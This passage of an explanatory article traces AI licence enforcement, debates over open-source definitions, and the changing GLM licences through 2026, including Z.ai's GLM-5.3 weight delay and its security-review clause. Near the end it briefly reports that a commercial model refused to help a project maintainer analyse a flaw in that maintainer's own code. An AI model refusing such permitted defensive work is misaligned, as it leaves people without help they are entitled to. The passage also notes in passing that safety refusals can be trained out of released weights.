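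A developer who did find a culprit might struggle in court. These licences mostly work by granting permission under copyright, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may not qualify for copyright. Unlike hand-written software, weights are produced by an automatic training process, with little direct human authorship. If a court agreed, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which could work against someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's form but would be much harder to use against someone who downloaded a leaked copy without agreeing to anything.

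It is unclear who would sue to enforce BLOOM's licence. It names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of about a thousand people whose project was already winding down in June 2022. It also does not specify which country's law applies or which court would hear a dispute. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) questioned the motives behind such licences, asking whether developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

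Enforcement has happened, mostly through hosting platforms. The RAIL Initiative's FAQ advises developers to talk to the offender first, then to ask the hosting platform to take the model down, and to treat a lawsuit as the exception. Hugging Face's rules from 2023 allow it to remove content that violates a licence, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the company removed models relating to Xi Jinping, China's leader, citing the licence of the project on which they were based. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script for downloading the weights, but the weights continued to circulate.

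The Xi Jinping case gives little encouragement to people who want licences to prevent harm, because it concerned a politician's image rather than fraud or discrimination. It also suggests how someone could use a broad clause, such as GLM-130B's ban on undermining China's "national unity", to get political material removed. Court rulings on a RAIL restriction are hard to find.

The restrictions probably have most effect on organisations with legal departments. A hospital or bank is likely to read the list and avoid the forbidden uses, but an anonymous fraudster has no reason to. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly concludes that developers can use RAILs to state what they expect of users, but that these licences are "insufficient on their own to govern downstream harms" and need other forms of oversight.

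### Open source or just open

BLOOM's licence allows commercial use but bans certain uses, such as giving medical advice, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The licences for GLM-130B and OPT-175B do not meet it either.

The RAIL Initiative agrees, and its FAQ answers the question of whether these are open source licences with a capitalised "NO". But the group still wants to call BLOOM's type of licence "open", because people can use, adapt, sell and share the model for any purpose not on the list. The group's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* reserves the prefix "Open" for licences that charge nothing and let users relicense the model as long as the restrictions stay attached. BLOOM's licence qualifies, but OPT-175B's does not, even though the group considers it a kind of RAIL.

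A developer who adapts BLOOM cannot release the result under MIT or Apache-2.0, because those licences would drop the 13 bans. Any project that accepts only open source components therefore has to leave BLOOM out.

The Open Source Initiative considered whether its existing definition of open source was adequate for AI systems, and hosted a proposal for a panel on the question, titled *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, kept the principle that anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, which rules out both use restrictions and application forms.

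As McDuff and colleagues summarise it, the new definition also requires developers to release the code for training and evaluating the model, and the training data where possible. A model with unrestricted weights but no training code would be open-weight but not open source AI.

Not everyone has accepted this. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, leading developers still use their own licences, and the boundary between "open source AI" and "open-weight AI" remains unsettled. The dispute is mostly about naming, since both sides agree that BLOOM's licence restricts use. The strict meaning of "open source" is more useful to people choosing a model, because they can then tell from the term whether a business can use the model freely. Zeng and colleagues used the term far more loosely in 2022, when they called OPT-175B an "open-source" effort while still waiting for its weights.

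## How GLM licences changed from 2023 to 2026

In the three years after GLM-130B, its developers went from banning commercial use to allowing almost any use. They loosened the terms for small models first, then for their flagship in July 2025. In August 2026 the company, by then called Z.ai, tightened the terms slightly by adding a condition for very large businesses.

The table gives each model's size with 16-bit weights.

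| Model | Weights released | Commercial use | Military use banned | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | No | Yes | 260 GB |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | Yes, under a later licence text | Yes | about 12 GB |
| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | After registration | Yes | about 18 GB |
| GLM-4-0414 | April 2025 | Yes (MIT) | No | about 64 GB for the largest version |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Yes (MIT) | No | about 710 GB |
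| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Yes (MIT) | No | about 1,490 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Yes (MIT) | No | about 1,510 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Yes (MIT) | No | about 640 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Yes, but the largest hosting companies need a security review | No | 1,508 GB |

### Small models first

ChatGLM-6B is a chat model with 6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. Zhipu AI's *The ChatGLM-6B License* repeats most of GLM-130B's licence, but it no longer limits use to non-commercial research and removes "commercial" from the list of forbidden purposes. A start-up could put the model into a product without registering. The licence kept the ban on military use, the clause on China's national security and the developers' right to withdraw permission.

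It is unclear when the developers first allowed commercial use. A copy of this licence on Hugging Face is undated, but it excludes ChatGLM2-6B "and subsequent models". ChatGLM2-6B came out in June 2023, and the wording probably dates from around then or later, so people who downloaded ChatGLM-6B in March may have accepted stricter terms. A company that built on the first model had to check the terms again before upgrading because of the exclusion.

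Zhipu AI offered its best models only through an API. These were ChatGLM-130B, the chat model built on GLM-130B, and GLM-4, its flagship of early 2024. Businesses could therefore use the weights of only those models that competed least with the company's paid service.

The developers called these small models open source, but a user complained in the repository for ChatGLM3, the third generation, that the model's licence restricted what people could do with it. The user asked for a free software licence, pointing to Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's use of the MIT licence, and predicted that ChatGLM3 would not spread widely without one. It is hard to find any reply from the developers.

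The rules became more detailed with GLM-4-9B in June 2024. Under *The glm-4-9b License*, the glm-4-9b Model Team lets academic researchers use the weights for free. Businesses can too, once they complete a registration form on the company's website. The licence lists no grounds for refusing a business, so registration looks more like a way to track users than to screen them.

A company that offers a product based on GLM-4-9B must prominently display "Built with glm-4". If it uses the model to train or improve another model, that model's name must begin with "glm-4", so a start-up could call its legal assistant glm-4-LawBot but not LawBot. These rules at least imply that people can distribute adapted versions, which GLM-130B's licence had left unclear.

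The old security clause covered anything that "may undermine" China's national security and unity. The developers also changed this, to cover behaviour that "endangers" national security and unity, which is probably a little safer for a foreign political scientist. But the licence was still revocable, so a company could lose its permission even after registering, adding the label and renaming its model.

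### The switch to MIT

The developers released the GLM-4-0414 family of models, including the weights, under the MIT licence in April 2025. In a reply to mrfakename, they encouraged people to "feel free to develop boldly", including for commercial use.

The switch removed the registration requirement, the naming rules, the right to withdraw permission and the clause sending disputes to a Beijing court. It also removed the bans on military use and on harming China's national security, which the developers had included in every earlier licence described here. An army or a critic of the Chinese government could now use the models on the same terms as anyone else.

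The July 2025 release of GLM-4.5 was a bigger commercial step, because this 355-billion-parameter model was the company's flagship and it too came under the MIT licence. GLM-5 followed in February 2026 with 744 billion parameters and the same licence, according to *Qwen announces new open-weights flagship update*, a news roundup from DeepLearning.AI.

Aohan Zeng was still working on these models. The technical report on GLM-5 lists Zeng first among its individual authors, with Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang at the end. Being listed first suggests a leading role in the technical work, but neither the author list nor Appendix E of the GLM-130B paper shows who chose its model's licence.

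Z.ai emphasised its licence when it released GLM-5.2. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got the model on 13 June 2026 and everyone else could download the weights three days later. The news circulated under the headline *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*. In the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes, Z.ai described the release as "Pure Open", with no regional limits.

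### The GLM-5.3 delay

Two months later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards first because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws.

In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". On CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, compared with 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and 83.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 but remained well below those of the best closed models.

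Z.ai arranged for selected security partners to evaluate the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Z.ai also set up a partnership programme that organisations could apply to join. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, reproduces the application form and invites organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply. The original was a Google form, like the one for GLM-130B. It is unclear how many organisations Z.ai accepted or what they received.

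This form had a different purpose from the 2022 one. Researchers had to apply for GLM-130B as long as the team controlled the weights, but anyone who missed the GLM-5.3 programme only had to wait. According to the same DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

The wait for the weights was short, though accounts of its length differ. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, dates their release to 28 August, while *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology company noze gives 25 August. Z.ai may have created the download page on the earlier date and opened it on the later one.

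Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the delay made anyone safer, as Cornelißen also concludes. It gave the partners time to look for problems and Z.ai time to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. Another skilled group could therefore have tried to develop similar abilities from the GLM-5.2 weights, which had been public since June.

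Cornelißen doubts that the release helped attackers much, because someone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. Cornelißen acknowledges that commercial models refuse some requests. These refusals can hamper defenders as well as attackers. That week, a commercial model had refused to help the maintainer of an open-source project analyse a flaw in the project's code.

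### The security review clause

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a new licence. According to noze, it follows MIT almost word for word and covers the code as well as the weights, but adds one condition. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, quote the clause in full. It applies to a company if two things are true:

- The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning that it lets customers run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.
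- The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than 10 billion US dollars over any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 for "any commercial purpose". Z.ai decides the review's scope and method, within reason.

The threshold applies to total revenue, so an electronics manufacturer with $12 billion in sales and a tiny model-hosting service would need a review, while a specialist hosting company with $9 billion in sales would not. A large retailer could put GLM-5.3 in its shopping assistant without a review, because the licence does not treat products with built-in AI features as hosting. It also exempts services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

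Brand and Lambert point out that the English text does not define "affiliates". The Chinese version uses a term defined in Chinese law, but that definition is of little help to an American company's lawyers. A start-up partly owned by a cloud provider might not know whether to add the provider's revenue to its own.

The clause is oddly targeted for a safety measure. The largest cloud companies have their own security departments, while a small, careless host can offer GLM-5.3 to anyone without a review. The best defence is that big platforms reach the most users, so safeguards there should cover the most people. Still, Z.ai could have banned criminal hacking, the danger it was worried about. The older GLM licences at least prohibited illegal use.

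GLM-5.3 does not qualify as open source because the clause requires some companies to get Z.ai's permission to use it. For nearly everyone else, the licence works like MIT. Z.ai also offered a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, according to its *GLM-5.3-Flash* page. The company had earlier let people try Flash anonymously as "Ox Alpha", according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the larger model about 94,000 times, by noze's count. Flash's smaller size probably explains more of the difference than its licence does.

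### GLM-5.4

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, again without the weights. It promised to release them "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*), but this time it gave no date.

The company also delayed the regular API until it had finished a safety evaluation, 罗 reported in the Beijing News (*智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, 2026). But anyone who subscribed to the coding service could use the model at once. Willison subscribed and found that the subscription key also worked through the same interface as the regular API. The API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai does not seem to have released the weights or announced their licence by then.

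### The hardware needed

Almost anyone may now use GLM weights, but far fewer people can run the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 1,508 GB, so it would need five of the 320 GB servers that the team designed GLM-130B to run on. At 8 bits, it could fit on one newer server with eight Nvidia H200 cards, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total.

Cornelißen lists the sizes of the compressed versions of GLM-5.3 made by the company Unsloth. The two 4-bit versions take up 365 and 467 GB, compared with about 70 GB for GLM-130B. GLM-130B could run on four RTX 3090 cards, but these versions would need 16 or 20 just to hold the weights. The smallest version, at roughly one bit per weight, is 217 GB and noticeably worse.

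Home use is barely possible. Cornelißen estimates that a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load the 467 GB version. That is expensive for a personal computer, though a machine with four RTX 3090s was also expensive.

GLM-5.3 also needs less computation per token than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. Willison gives about 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. GLM-130B uses all 130 billion of its parameters for every token. But GLM-5.3 may need any of its weights for the next token, so the computer still has to keep all of them available.

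GLM-5.4 could ease the memory problem because it runs some of its layers several times for each token, which gives it the depth of a larger network without extra weights. This may not help for long, since Z.ai has said that its next model will be significantly larger, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). *AI进化速递* (2026), the same outlet's news summary, reports that the model is expected in December with 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,500 GB, as much as GLM-5.3 takes up uncompressed.

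### Why the terms loosened

Z.ai has presented its openness as a matter of principle, as in the slogan about frontier intelligence. But that slogan dates from 2026, after the company dropped registration and the use restrictions in 2025. A clear statement of why it dropped them is hard to find, and most explanations come from observers or are inferred from the timing.

Competition is the most convincing explanation for the move to MIT. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT in January 2025, and Brand and Lambert say this led many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache-2.0 that year. GLM-4-0414 followed under MIT in April. A developer choosing between two similar models had little reason to pick the one that required a form and a label, as the person who complained about ChatGLM3 had warned.

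Another possible explanation for the change of licence is that the US government put Zhipu AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, in the same month that R1 came out. The listing may have made foreign customers wary of dealing with the company. With MIT-licensed weights, they could get the model from another host without signing a contract with Zhipu AI. In the online discussion of GLM-5.2, one user liked being able to choose American providers that kept no data. This shows why such an arrangement is attractive, but not that the listing caused the change. The listing and R1 came too close together for the timing to help separate their effects.

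American restrictions seem to have influenced how Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released the model to subscribers one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models. Lambert notes the unusual Saturday launch in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and infers that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of anger at Anthropic over limits on AI researchers. That could explain the date and the slogan, but not the MIT licence, which Z.ai had already been using for more than a year.

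Revenue from hosted services helps explain how Z.ai could afford to give the weights away. Few customers can run a 753-billion-parameter model themselves, so most will pay someone to run it for them. Z.ai gives its own subscribers new models first, and its API can cost as little as a quarter of the price of comparable American models. The plan's weakness is that the MIT licence lets Amazon or any other cloud company sell access to the same model without paying Z.ai.

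Revenue sharing may be part of the reason for the GLM-5.3 clause. On 6 October Amazon's cloud division added the model to its Bedrock service and agreed to share the revenue with Zhipu AI (钛媒体, *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*). Zhipu AI had reached similar agreements with Alibaba's cloud service and several foreign providers, and had called revenue sharing abroad a promising source of income. Amazon and Alibaba are far above the $10 billion threshold. The clause requires only a security review and does not mention payment, but having to approve its largest potential competitors puts Zhipu AI in a better position to negotiate with them.

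Other Chinese developers have been more direct about money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting companies to reach a commercial agreement, and MiniMax requires one for its M3 model above a certain revenue, according to Brand and Lambert. Google and Meta, by contrast, have moved to Apache-2.0. Competition may explain both the earlier loosening and the recent tightening. In 2025 a Chinese developer with a restrictive licence risked losing users to DeepSeek, but by the summer of 2026 several of the strongest Chinese models had licence conditions, and Z.ai's conditions affected very few users.
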